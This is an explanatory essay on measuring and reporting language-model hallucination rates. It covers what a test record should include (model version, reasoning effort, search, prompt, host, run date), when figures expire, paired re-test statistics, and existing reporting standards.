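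The same applies to any model that wrote questions. GPT-5-mini wrote HalluHard's research and medical questions, graded the answers, and was one of the models tested. Readers should know about this overlap, though it doesn't invalidate GPT-5-mini's 75.9% hallucination rate.

The dates of the source documents matter because a model has no training data about events after its cut-off. Fan and colleagues used papers published up to 2023 and guidelines available before 2023, so that these were probably in every model's training data. A test suite about last month's court rulings would instead measure whether a model abstains when its training data can't contain the answer. The record should include the earliest and latest dates of the source documents, to the month, and the model's training cut-off if the developer publishes one.

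*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates for six families of open models in 30 languages, using long answers to questions drawn from Wikipedia. Models produced more hallucinated text in languages with a large presence online because their answers in those languages were longer. The rate adjusted for length appeared unrelated to how much of a language is online. For example, a 300-word answer with 12 hallucinated words has twice as much hallucinated text as a 150-word answer with 6, but both have a rate of 4%.

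Ul Islam and colleagues found no simple relationship between the hallucination rate and the size of a language's online presence, but this doesn't show that the rate is the same in every language, so a tester can't assume that an English rate applies to Turkish. They trained their detection model on machine-translated examples and had human labels in only five languages to check it against. The record should give the language of the questions, and of the documents and answers if those differ.

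Finally, a report that names a suite also needs to state its version and the portion that the tester used. Vectara replaced the articles behind its leaderboard with a larger and harder set but kept the leaderboard's name. HalluHard has 950 questions. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 500 conversations per build, using 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three claim-based subjects and all 200 programming questions.

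### The retrieval corpus

When a system answers from documents, an abstention can be a fault or the right response, depending on whether the documents contain the answer. Suppose a system is asked 100 questions about a company's files, and the files contain the answers to only 70 of them. On those 70, it gets 60 right and 3 wrong, and declines 7. On the other 30, it declines 27 and invents an answer to 3. Only 7 of its 34 abstentions were on questions the files could answer, so the combined result of 60 correct, 6 wrong and 34 declined makes the system look overcautious. The combined error rate is 6%, but the system was wrong on about 4% of the questions with an answer in the files and 10% of those without one.

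To obtain this split, a tester can check whether the index contains a document that supports the reference answer to each question. It also helps to record separately whether the search step fetched that document. The search step needs fixing if it missed a document in the index, and the model is at fault if it contradicted a document it was given. Fan and colleagues exclude search failures from their definition of hallucination, although the user gets a wrong answer either way.

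Some tests contain only questions that can't be answered from the document. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* has 204 questions about a metric that doesn't appear in the document. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. These scores measure resistance to inventing evidence, and a program that always declined would also get 100%. Fable's row, at the top, is labeled "agentic" and the next seven aren't, so its lead may be partly due to a different setup.

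For a private index, the record should give its name, snapshot date and number of documents. A checksum (a short code computed from the files that changes if any file does) lets a later tester confirm that the index is the same. Nobody can take a snapshot of the whole web, so when a system uses web search, testers should save the addresses and text of the pages it opened.

The web may also contain the benchmark's answers. Epoch AI warns that a system with web access can find the original dataset, or sites that have copied parts of it, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. The record should include that list too.

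### Which version of the model?

The computer scientist Martin Monperrus asks language models for facts about himself and counts the false ones. His results table lists each model's name, the provider he used and the date of the query. For example, he queried "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" on 14 August 2025 and "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest" on 17 April 2025.

The first name ends in a date and refers to a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change. The second is a movable name, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time, so someone who repeats the second test with the same name may get a different model. Movable names don't always contain the word "latest", so a tester has to check whether the provider treats a name as fixed or movable. If the provider's reply includes the exact version that handled the request, the tester should record it.

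Even when a model's name includes a date, readers have to trust that the company hasn't changed the model since. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* points out that outsiders can't see what a company adds to or removes from a closed model behind an API, the interface other programs use to reach it. If a model's weights are published, the tester can record the exact files.

### Reasoning effort and temperature

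Many models now have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. Fan and colleagues varied it on the legal questions, without web search.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not reported |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 with no reasoning did about as well as Claude, but with high effort it led by 19 points. If a comparison gives only the models' names, readers can't tell which of these results it shows. GPT-5.2 also did worse on medium effort than on low, but that may be chance, because each rate comes from about 1,450 claims in only 100 conversations, and errors within a conversation tend to cluster.

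Recording the effort level as "default" isn't enough. Fan and colleagues ran every model at its default effort in their main experiment. The legal result for GPT-5.2-thinking matches the medium row above, and Claude's matches the high row, so the default was apparently medium for GPT-5.2-thinking and high for Claude.

Reasoning seems to matter less on some other tests. On HalluWorld's hard subset, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average hallucination rate of 19.5% in its ordinary form and 17.8% in a form marked "(T)", presumably for thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 20.0% and 17.9%, though on one of the 12 combinations its rate was higher in the "(T)" form, at 31.2% compared with 25.0%.

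The evidence for recording temperature is weak. Fan and colleagues found rates largely stable across temperatures. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and average accuracy ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. Temperature is still worth recording, because the default in four common testing programs ranges from 0 to 1 and writing down one number takes little effort.

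### Search and other tools

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard, but almost all of the improvement came from the research and medical questions, where its rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. Its rate fell by 12 points on legal questions and rose by 3 on programming questions. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal questions rose by 2 points with search. Both increases are small enough to be chance. A tester who ran only the legal questions would have concluded that search did nothing for GPT-5.2-thinking.

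Search also changed which model did better. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lower average without it, and Claude had the lower average with it.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report faulty references, such as a paper that doesn't exist, separately from claims that the cited source doesn't support. When search was added, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

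Search eliminated most of the invented references, but the remaining errors are harder to spot. Claude's overall hallucination rate on research questions with search was 29.6%, and at most 7.0 percentage points of that can involve a faulty reference. At least three-quarters of its hallucinated claims therefore cited a real source that didn't support them, and a user who only checks that the links work would miss these.

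Part of the gap between the two models may come from the sources they used. GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results, while Claude cited encyclopedias more. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in unsupported claims. If so, the record needs more than "web search: on". It should name the search tool, say whether it can open full documents and PDFs, and give any limit on the number of searches.

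HalluHard's project site, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives a rate of about 30% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search. The paper's table supports that figure for Claude but lists 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Such loose rounding hides a difference of 8 points, so reports should give a separate rate for each build, at least to the nearest whole percent, and preferably the counts as well.

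Google's FACTS benchmark also suggests that search narrows the differences between models. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%. On the search test they scored 83.8% and 73.2%, which reduced the gap from about 46 points to about 11. Unlike HalluHard's comparison, this one isn't controlled, because the two tests use different questions. The scores also measure accuracy, so Claude's 30.6% from memory doesn't mean that it answered the other 69.4% of questions wrongly.

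For a system that carries out long tasks, the record should also name the scaffold, the software that runs the model, gives it tools and sends it instructions. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The size of the effect on hallucinations could be quite different.

### Prompt wording

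Small differences in prompt layout probably matter little for today's reasoning models on simple tests. Epoch AI found no significant effect in a trial with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. That benchmark is multiple choice, and its prompts ask for an answer without mentioning uncertainty, so the finding doesn't cover wording that affects whether a model abstains.

In a controlled comparison from 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, once without and once with an instruction to guess. The last two rows below are calculated from their results.

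| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Plain question | With instruction to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong (overall error rate) | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 1.5% |
| Error rate when answering | 57% | 78% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 25% | 98% |

The added wording nearly quadrupled the overall error rate. The model, the questions and the grading rules were the same in both columns.

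There is less evidence for the opposite instruction, to admit uncertainty. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped on AbstentionBench, but an open model still gave wrong dates when told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. The effect evidently varies by model and question. AA-Omniscience includes such an instruction and a plain SimpleQA run doesn't, so the prompt may explain part of any difference between their rates.

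The form of the answer also affects the result. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on short questions than in long conversations, where the prompt demanded cited claims. In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates also tended to rise from turn to turn, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, hallucination rates fell because the follow-ups tended to narrow the task from building a program to fixing one function.

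A tester should publish the exact system prompt and question template, along with the number of turns. Nobody can repeat the test from a paraphrase such as "we asked the model to be careful". If the conversation has several turns, the tester should also state whether the rate is an average across turns or comes from the last turn.

### Who ran the model

Many companies host the same open-weight model on their own servers, and each company's hosted version is called an endpoint. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure how much the choice of company matters.

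Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* compares each endpoint with a reference copy of the model. Artificial Analysis downloads the official weights and runs this copy on its own hardware, following the developer's recommended setup. It gives the reference copy and each endpoint the same three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks run three times, 250 hard academic questions run ten times, and 25 questions about long documents run ten times. The three tests have equal weight, and an endpoint's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the reference's. An endpoint counts as different from the reference only if the 95% interval for its score excludes 100%.

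Some endpoints scored far below the reference. For GLM-5.2, the most restrictive endpoints had at most half the reference's accuracy on academic questions, because they cut off responses before the model finished reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, while the reference scored 37%. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro were much closer, and most endpoints matched the reference.

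These gaps are probably larger than those an ordinary user would notice, because Artificial Analysis deliberately favoured difficult questions. The intervals come from variation between repeated runs, so they show whether endpoints differ on these questions, but not how they would compare on new ones. This limitation matters most for the long-document test, which has only 25 questions. Version 1.1, from November 2026, narrowed its intervals.

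The index measures accuracy, not hallucinations, and a bad host could make a hallucination rate look better. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 20. If a host cuts off 20 responses at random before they reach an answer, and the grader treats these as abstentions, the expected result is 40 correct, 24 wrong and 36 declined. The overall error rate drops from 30% to 24%, although the service has got worse. If the grader treats the cut-off responses as wrong, the rate rises to 44%. The record should therefore count empty and cut-off responses separately, and state the output limit.

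The host may also ignore the tester's settings. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, the reasoning setting never reached the model, which performed the same at all three levels. Artificial Analysis found that some endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same setting. Testers can use the average number of tokens per response to check whether the model did the reasoning they requested.

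The record should name the host and any service between the tester and the host. For a model run on the tester's own hardware, it should give the serving software, its version and the numerical precision of the weights, as Artificial Analysis does for its reference copies.

### The run date

A hallucination rate may appear with the dates of the model's release, the test run and publication, which can be months apart. Only the test date shows when the system produced its answers. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Kalai and colleagues ran it on SimpleQA in February 2026, and *Nature* published the results on 28 May 2026.

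The release date belongs with the model's version. If the tester used a model name that can point to different versions over time, the run date is the main clue to which version answered. If the system searched the web, the run date also shows roughly which pages existed. The publication date shows only when readers could first see the figure. A reader who mistakes it for the run date will think the evidence is newer than it is.

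The tester should give the exact date of the run, or the first and last dates if it takes several days. Artificial Analysis gives only the last, which is adequate for a short run but could hide a change of version during a long one. If the tester later regrades saved responses, the regrading needs its own date, because the answers still date from the original run.

Published figures can change without a new run date. On the evening of 4 September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had changed several benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra since announcing the model the day before. Anyone who quotes a rate from a web page should therefore note the day they read it and keep a copy.

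## When should a hallucination figure expire?

A hallucination figure expires when it stops being evidence about the system in use. Suppose a chatbot answered 4% of the questions in a test wrongly in March, and the developer replaced the model in June. The 4% is still an accurate record of the March test, but someone deciding in July whether to trust the chatbot should not rely on it.

A hallucination figure can expire because of a change to the model, the test suite, the grader, or the prompt and documents around the model. After a change of model or prompt, the old figure describes a different build. After a change of suite or grader, the old figure is still informative about the current build but is no longer comparable with newer figures. A suite can also go out of date even if nobody edits it, because the facts in its answer key change.

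### When the model changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of a changing model, is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many readers took as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

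The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that the model's usual answer had changed but not its ability. When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, the drop in accuracy was smaller but still large, from 84% to 51%. Another headline result was that less of GPT-4's code ran as delivered, largely because the June version put formatting marks around it.

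The study also found that the June version answered opinion questions less often, and that kind of change can lower a hallucination rate by itself. OpenAI had announced both versions, so the study shows what can happen when a provider switches an existing model name to a newer version, not that a model can change in secret.

Unannounced changes to a hosted model are harder to detect, as Joshi (2026) found in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*. The study used a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. The model estimates how likely each enemy piece is to hold the role, and the software records which piece actually does. A score above zero means the model's estimates were worse than giving every piece the same probability. The test measures stated beliefs rather than hallucination, but anyone who repeats a hallucination test on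 a hosted model faces the same problem.

After testing Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in an earlier study, Joshi rebuilt the test software and ran it under the same model name 18 to 21 days after the first runs. The new score was a third to a half of the earlier one. A reader who saw only the two scores might have concluded that Google had improved the model.

To check, Joshi ran the original and rebuilt set-ups on the same day.

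| Set-up | When | Games | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Earlier study | 60 | +0.070 | 0.043 to 0.094 |
| Original | Later | 100 | +0.053 | 0.033 to 0.071 |
| Rebuilt | Same day as the row above | 100 | +0.010 | −0.004 to 0.023 |

On that one day, the two set-ups' results differed by 0.043, with an interval of 0.018 to 0.067. The set-ups differ in six ways. For example, the rebuilt one turns the model's reasoning on and asks for the move and the belief in separate calls. Joshi changed all six together, so nobody can tell which mattered.

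The first two rows show the same set-up at different times. The score fell by 0.017, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.048 to a rise of 0.016, so the model may or may not have changed. Joshi warns against reading this as evidence that it stayed the same. Running more games later would not have settled the matter, because the first run had only 60 games, and that alone kept the margin of error at 0.025 or more. A tester who may want to use a result as a baseline should make the first run large, since nobody can enlarge it afterwards.

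Model performance can also change over longer periods. Joshi cites an 18-month study by Venugopal and colleagues (2026), who found that the performance of GPT models on materials-science tasks varied by 9% to 43%. They attribute part of the variation to unannounced updates and version swaps.

A figure for one model is also weak evidence about its successor. With the rebuilt set-up, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than an even spread of probability in two runs of 150 games, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than an even spread in both of its runs. The models differ in size class as well as age, so the newer release may not be the only reason for the improvement. Someone who still quoted the old result for "Gemini" would wrongly imply that the newer model also does worse than an even spread.

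### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), covers 22 questions. Staff marked the repeated responses by hand for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and doubt, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on civic subjects. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

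TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of them gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. England's women's team won the European Championship in both years. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

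A change in a model's answers does not show that its developers changed the model. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked ChatGPT each question ten times in identical wording. For several claims, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

Randomness alone can produce a lot of apparent drift. If an unchanged chatbot has a 30% chance of getting a question wrong each time, its answer will switch between right and wrong from one day to the next 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). To distinguish random variation from a real change, a tester has to ask the question several times a day. Three wrong answers out of ten every day would suggest a stable system with random output. No wrong answers for a month, followed by nine wrong out of ten every day, would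 suggest that something had changed.

The documents that a chatbot finds online might also change. On 4 August, Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber, the fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals recorded in July from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August, mistakenly leaving in the arrivals on 1 August itself. The same model could not have made that mistake in mid-July, because the total up to 1 August did not yet exist.

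Ten weeks of daily answers are good evidence about consistency on these 22 questions, but they only weakly support an overall hallucination rate, because each question still accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the result.

### When the suite changes

For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which no longer separate models because most models answer them correctly. The suite shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Artificial Analysis notes on its leaderboard that most models score lower because the dataset changed, not because the models got worse.

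The removal affects some measures far more than others. In the hypothetical case below, a model gets 2,900 of the 3,000 removed questions right.

| | Original 6,000 questions | Remaining 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,600 | 700 |
| Wrong | 1,200 | 1,140 |
| Abstained | 1,200 | 1,160 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 38% |
| Error rate when answering | 25% | 62% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 50% | 50% |
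| Net score | 40 | −15 |

The responses to the remaining questions are the same, but the overall error rate nearly doubles and the net score turns negative. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, which is the wrong share of non-correct responses, hardly changes because its denominator excludes correct answers. So despite the defects described earlier, it is more stable than the other measures when a tester removes easy questions.

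A suite can also become easier without any edit if its questions and answers leak into training data. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the others private, so it can compare the two sets. If models had memorised the published answers, they would do better on the public questions. When version 1.1 launched, the correlation between public and private net scores across 86 models was 0.991, and the public score was on average 0.2 points lower, which is good evidence against a widespread leak.

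The 0.991 correlation between public and private scores is weaker evidence about any one model than about the 86 models as a group. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, individual models would still typically fall about 3 points from the trend line. A developer that had trained on the public questions might therefore gain a few points without much effect on the correlation, so a buyer should check the gap between the particular model's public and private scores. That comparison would still miss a leak that affected both sets equally, which is possible because testers send even the private questions to a provider's servers whenever they test a hosted model.

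### When the answer key goes out of date

SimpleQA's designers asked for answers that would not change over time. A test suite about benefit rates, officeholders or current medical guidance can't meet that condition. Joshi cites *When Benchmarks Age*, by Jiang and colleagues (2026), for the finding that fixed tests of factual accuracy deteriorate as the facts in them become outdated.

An outdated answer key can penalise the better model, as one of Full Fact's questions shows. The British government pays asylum seekers a weekly allowance, and TRT Haber reports that one rate rose from £8.86 to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the old figure. A grader with an answer key from May 2025 would mark those answers correct and mark £9.95 as a hallucination.

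If 12 of the 300 reference answers in a test suite were out of date, a system that gave the current answer to every question would appear to have a 4% error rate. The tester can avoid this by recording the date of each reference answer and checking those that could change before every run. If a fact has changed between two runs, the tester should leave that question out of the comparison or grade each response against the answer that was correct on the day of its run.

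Putting a date in the question ("What was the weekly rate in May 2025?") also keeps the answer key valid, but it changes what the question measures. A model could answer it correctly and still give the old rate to someone who asks what the allowance is now.

Wrong answer keys, like a grader's false flags, matter more as models improve. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a system with a true rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of about 1.5%. A suite with that much error can't rank the best systems, and the tester should repair or retire it. Other good reasons to retire a suite are a large gap between public and private scores and a subject that changes faster than anyone can check the keys. If saturation is the only problem, the tester should usually remove questions instead, as Artificial Analysis did, and give the new version its own name and series of results.

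### When the grader changes

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the model that grades AA-Omniscience from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna. It chose the new grader because it agreed strongly with human judgement, and updated all the published scores on its site. Jackson and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the original results, so the suite had at least three graders in its first year.

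Artificial Analysis reports that most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, and that the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. These figures give little idea of the effect on hallucination rates, because the index combines AA-Omniscience with other evaluations. Two of those got the same new grader on the same day, and another, a banking test, moved to a new version. In the later version 5.0.1 of the index, the hallucination component has a weight of 5%. If the weight was similar in August, a model's hallucination rate could have changed by almost 20 percentage points and moved its index score by less than one point.

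Changes that large are possible, since Valjakka and colleagues found larger ones when they changed only the grading prompt. Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis' change had such a large effect, but only separate before-and-after results for AA-Omniscience would show how large it was.

When the grader changes, a tester can regrade the saved answers without running the model again. Suppose the old grader flagged 12 of 300 saved answers and the new grader flags 18 of the same 300. The answers are identical, so the rise from 4% to 6% comes entirely from the grader. If the new grader also flags 18 of 300 answers from a new model, the fair comparison is 6% with 6%. Without the regrading, a reader would compare 6% with 4% and conclude that the new model was worse.

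A change of grader makes the published percentage out of date, but the underlying answers remain usable. If someone kept them, the tester can regrade them to update the figure without running the model again.

### When the prompt or the documents change

The model receives the system prompt with every question, so changing the prompt can affect every answer. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, the instruction to guess had a very large effect. Most edits will do far less, but a tester can't tell which ones are harmless just by reading them, so any edit to the prompt calls for a re-test.

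A new document may affect many questions or none. A typical retrieval system scores passages for relevance to the question and gives the model the best few, say five. The new document can change the answer only if it changes those five passages.

Suppose a company's assistant searches 10,000 documents, and someone adds a travel policy that raises the hotel limit from £120 to £150 without deleting the old policy. Seven of the 300 test questions depend on the limit. The search may now return both amounts, and the model may answer with the old one. If it gets all seven wrong, the overall error rate rises by 2.3 percentage points because of one added document. Even a document with no relevant facts can cause errors if it displaces the only passage with the answer from the search results.

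Adding a useful document can also change which response is right. If the old index had no parental-leave policy, the system was right to decline questions about parental leave. Once someone adds the policy, declining them is an error, and both the answer key and the figure need updating.

Suppose the new document is a canteen menu, and for all 300 questions the search step returns the same five passages in the same order as before. The model's input is then identical, so adding the menu can't have caused any change in the answers. The tester can check whether the passages match by running only the search step on the old and new indexes, without generating or grading answers. Only questions whose search results differ need a re-test.

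Running the search is necessary because common scoring formulas give more weight to rare words. An added document makes some words less rare and can reorder passages that were already there. The check is less reliable when the model writes its own search queries, since these may differ from run to run. It also covers only the questions in the suite. If employees start asking about the canteen, the old figure may still be correct for the suite but no longer reflect what people use the system for.

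Chatbots that search the web face this kind of change all the time. In August 2026, Full Fact described publishing fact checks of false claims and then asking chatbots about those claims again. Some now answered correctly and cited the new article, while others were still wrong. Publishing a relevant document therefore doesn't guarantee a correction, because a chatbot may not find it or use it properly.

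### Three rules for expiry

The simplest rule is that a figure expires whenever the build changes. This suits a company that controls its own system, because it knows when it has changed the model, the prompt or the index. But the rule is too strict for a company that adds documents every day, which would never have a valid figure. The search comparison mostly solves this, because the company can keep the figure after a document change that leaves the model's input the same.

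Outsiders can't apply the rule reliably, because they may not know that a hosted model has changed. A fixed period is more practical for them, since anyone can check it from the run date. But its length is arbitrary, and neither Joshi's results nor the longer materials-science study supports a particular number of months. A three-month limit is too long if the provider replaces the model the next day, and unnecessary if the tester runs a fixed copy of the weights with the same documents and settings. Three months still seems a sensible default for a hosted model, mainly because new versions arrive so often. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash while Joshi was still running his main tests.

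Under the third rule, a figure stays in use until a re-test fails. This is the only rule that requires measuring whether the system's behaviour has changed. Re-testing takes more work than checking a date, and a small re-test can miss a change that matters.

The rules work better together. A figure should expire as soon as there is a known change to the model or prompt, or when it fails a re-test. Otherwise, it should expire after the fixed period unless a new run supports it.

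### A re-test of 300 questions

Suppose a system gave wrong answers to 12 of 300 fixed questions, an overall error rate of 4%. Three months later, the tester reruns the same questions and grades both sets of answers with the same grader. The system now gives wrong answers to 12 questions it did not get wrong before, and right answers to three it did. It therefore has 21 errors (12 + 12 − 3), an overall error rate of 7%.

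The exact paired test uses only the 15 questions that changed. If the system were the same, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is

(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2^15 = 576 / 32,768, or about 0.018.

Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.035. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the re-test fails and the 4% figure expires. The estimated rise is 3 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.5 to 5.5 points.

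The tester should then read the 12 new errors. If ten of them concern one replaced policy document, they are not independent and the p-value is too small. The remedy is also different, because the company can fix the document and rerun those questions.

A re-test that counts only errors can also miss a change in abstention. Suppose the overall error rate is unchanged, but the system now abstains on 30 questions it used to answer correctly, and correctly answers 5 on which it used to abstain. The system has become less useful, and the same test applied to correct answers gives a p-value below 0.0001. So the tester should compare correct answers as well as errors.

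Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If 12 answers had changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the rate would have risen from 4% to 6%, a 50% increase in errors, but p would be about 0.24. The interval for the change would run from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 5, so "no significant change" would be a misleading summary.

It is better to decide in advance how large a rise would matter, and to renew the figure only if the interval excludes a rise that large. With five changes in each direction, the interval is roughly ±2 points, so the figure could be renewed under a tolerance of 3 points but not under one of 1 point. The smaller tolerance would require a larger test suite.

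Frequent re-testing makes false alarms more likely. If each monthly re-test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%, or somewhat less because all the re-tests share the same baseline. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 would allow for this, but it would make real changes harder to detect. With 15 changed answers, a 12 to 3 split would no longer be enough, and at least 14 to 1 would be needed.

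### Cost, silent changes and retired models

Testers can keep rerunning the same short factual questions at little cost. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues cost $2,779 and produced about 86,500 answers, not counting the extra calls for the consistency check, so each answer cost at most about 3 cents on average. At that price, 300 answers would cost less than $10.

The objection is stronger for long answers, especially when tests need expert graders. Repeating Magesh and colleagues' hand-grading of legal answers every month would be impractical. But a figure can expire without a re-test. A tester who can't afford another run can still label the result "tested in May 2024, not repeated since" and stop presenting it as current.

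Providers can change hosted models without announcing it, which is a good reason to give a hallucination figure a fixed expiry period and to watch for warning signs before it ends. A company can track its assistant's abstention rate and average answer length during ordinary use, without reference answers. In Joshi's original set-up, the share of responses in a valid format fell from 82% to 72% between the two dates, while the main comparison was inconclusive. Joshi does not take this as evidence that Google changed the model. A similar shift in a company's assistant would still justify an early re-test, although a change in what users ask could also cause it.

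Once a provider withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't run it again, and its hallucination figure becomes a historical record. The figure may still help someone judge an answer the model gave while it was in service, but a buyer needs a new test of the replacement.

After a model is retired, a tester who saved its responses can still regrade them with a new grader or a repaired answer key. If a new version of the suite only removes questions, the tester can also recalculate the model's results on the questions that remain. Saved responses don't show how the model would have answered a new question. If the model's weights were published, a tester who kept the files and a record of the settings can still run it on new questions.

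## What do existing standards require, and what would a complete report contain?

None of the best-known reporting standards for AI tests is specific to hallucination rates. The oldest are the model card, which describes a trained model, and the datasheet, which describes a dataset. The system cards that developers now publish with new models follow the same idea. But a model card has no set place to record how a tester queried the model, and a datasheet has none for the test conditions, so a reader couldn't reconstruct a hallucination rate from either.

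Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) propose requirements specifically for hallucination tests in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. Developers should be able to repeat a test in-house before they submit a model to a public leaderboard. The questions, code and scores should be open to everyone. Subject experts should take part from the start, because people outside a field don't know what to ask.

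Their definition of a hallucination differs from the ones most testers use. It covers any statement made without qualifying language that an expert judges incoherent, false or unverified, so it excludes false answers that are suitably hedged. An answer with no source counts as unverified. "Michio Sugeno" is the correct answer to the SimpleQA question about the Rosenblatt Award, but a model that gave it without a hedge or a source would be hallucinating under this definition. Testers therefore have to state their definition with any figure they report, whichever standard they follow.

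The evidence for involving experts early is a case study with 64 questions, one political consultant and one physician. The consultant helped write the voting questions. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public material, and the physician supplied diagnoses afterwards. Norman and colleagues conclude that metrics lack validity when experts join late. Their conclusion is plausible, but a study with two experts is weak evidence for a rule about every benchmark.

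### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed of the general standards, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, not for hallucination tests. They revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a test with a model as grader and no human comparison group faces 22 of them. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting the rest. The criteria that matter most for a hallucination rate are these:

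| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Number the model answered | Size of the original test and how the tester chose a subset |
| Model version | Versions tested, their safeguards, and whether any matches the released version | If none matches, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Settings | Prompting, sampling method, tools and scaffold | Prompt design, temperature and token limits |
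| Automated grader | Base model and outline of the grading instructions | Any modifications, a sample prompt and the number of grades per answer |
| Check on the grader | Whether anyone compared it with people or another grader | Level of agreement, or a reason for not checking |
| Summary statistic | The statistic that best represents performance | A reason for the choice |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | Number of runs |

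The split between the columns is mostly sensible, but the number of runs belongs in the first one. It takes one word to report, and the reader can't interpret the interval without it. The row on checking the grader also has a loophole, since a tester who never checked the grader can still get full credit by explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues accept such cases because STREAM scores the quality of the reporting and leaves the reader to judge the quality of the test.

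All the facts have to be in a single document. If the paper that introduced a benchmark describes its human comparison group but the developer's model report doesn't, the report fails that criterion. Readers then don't have to search several papers for facts the developer already has.

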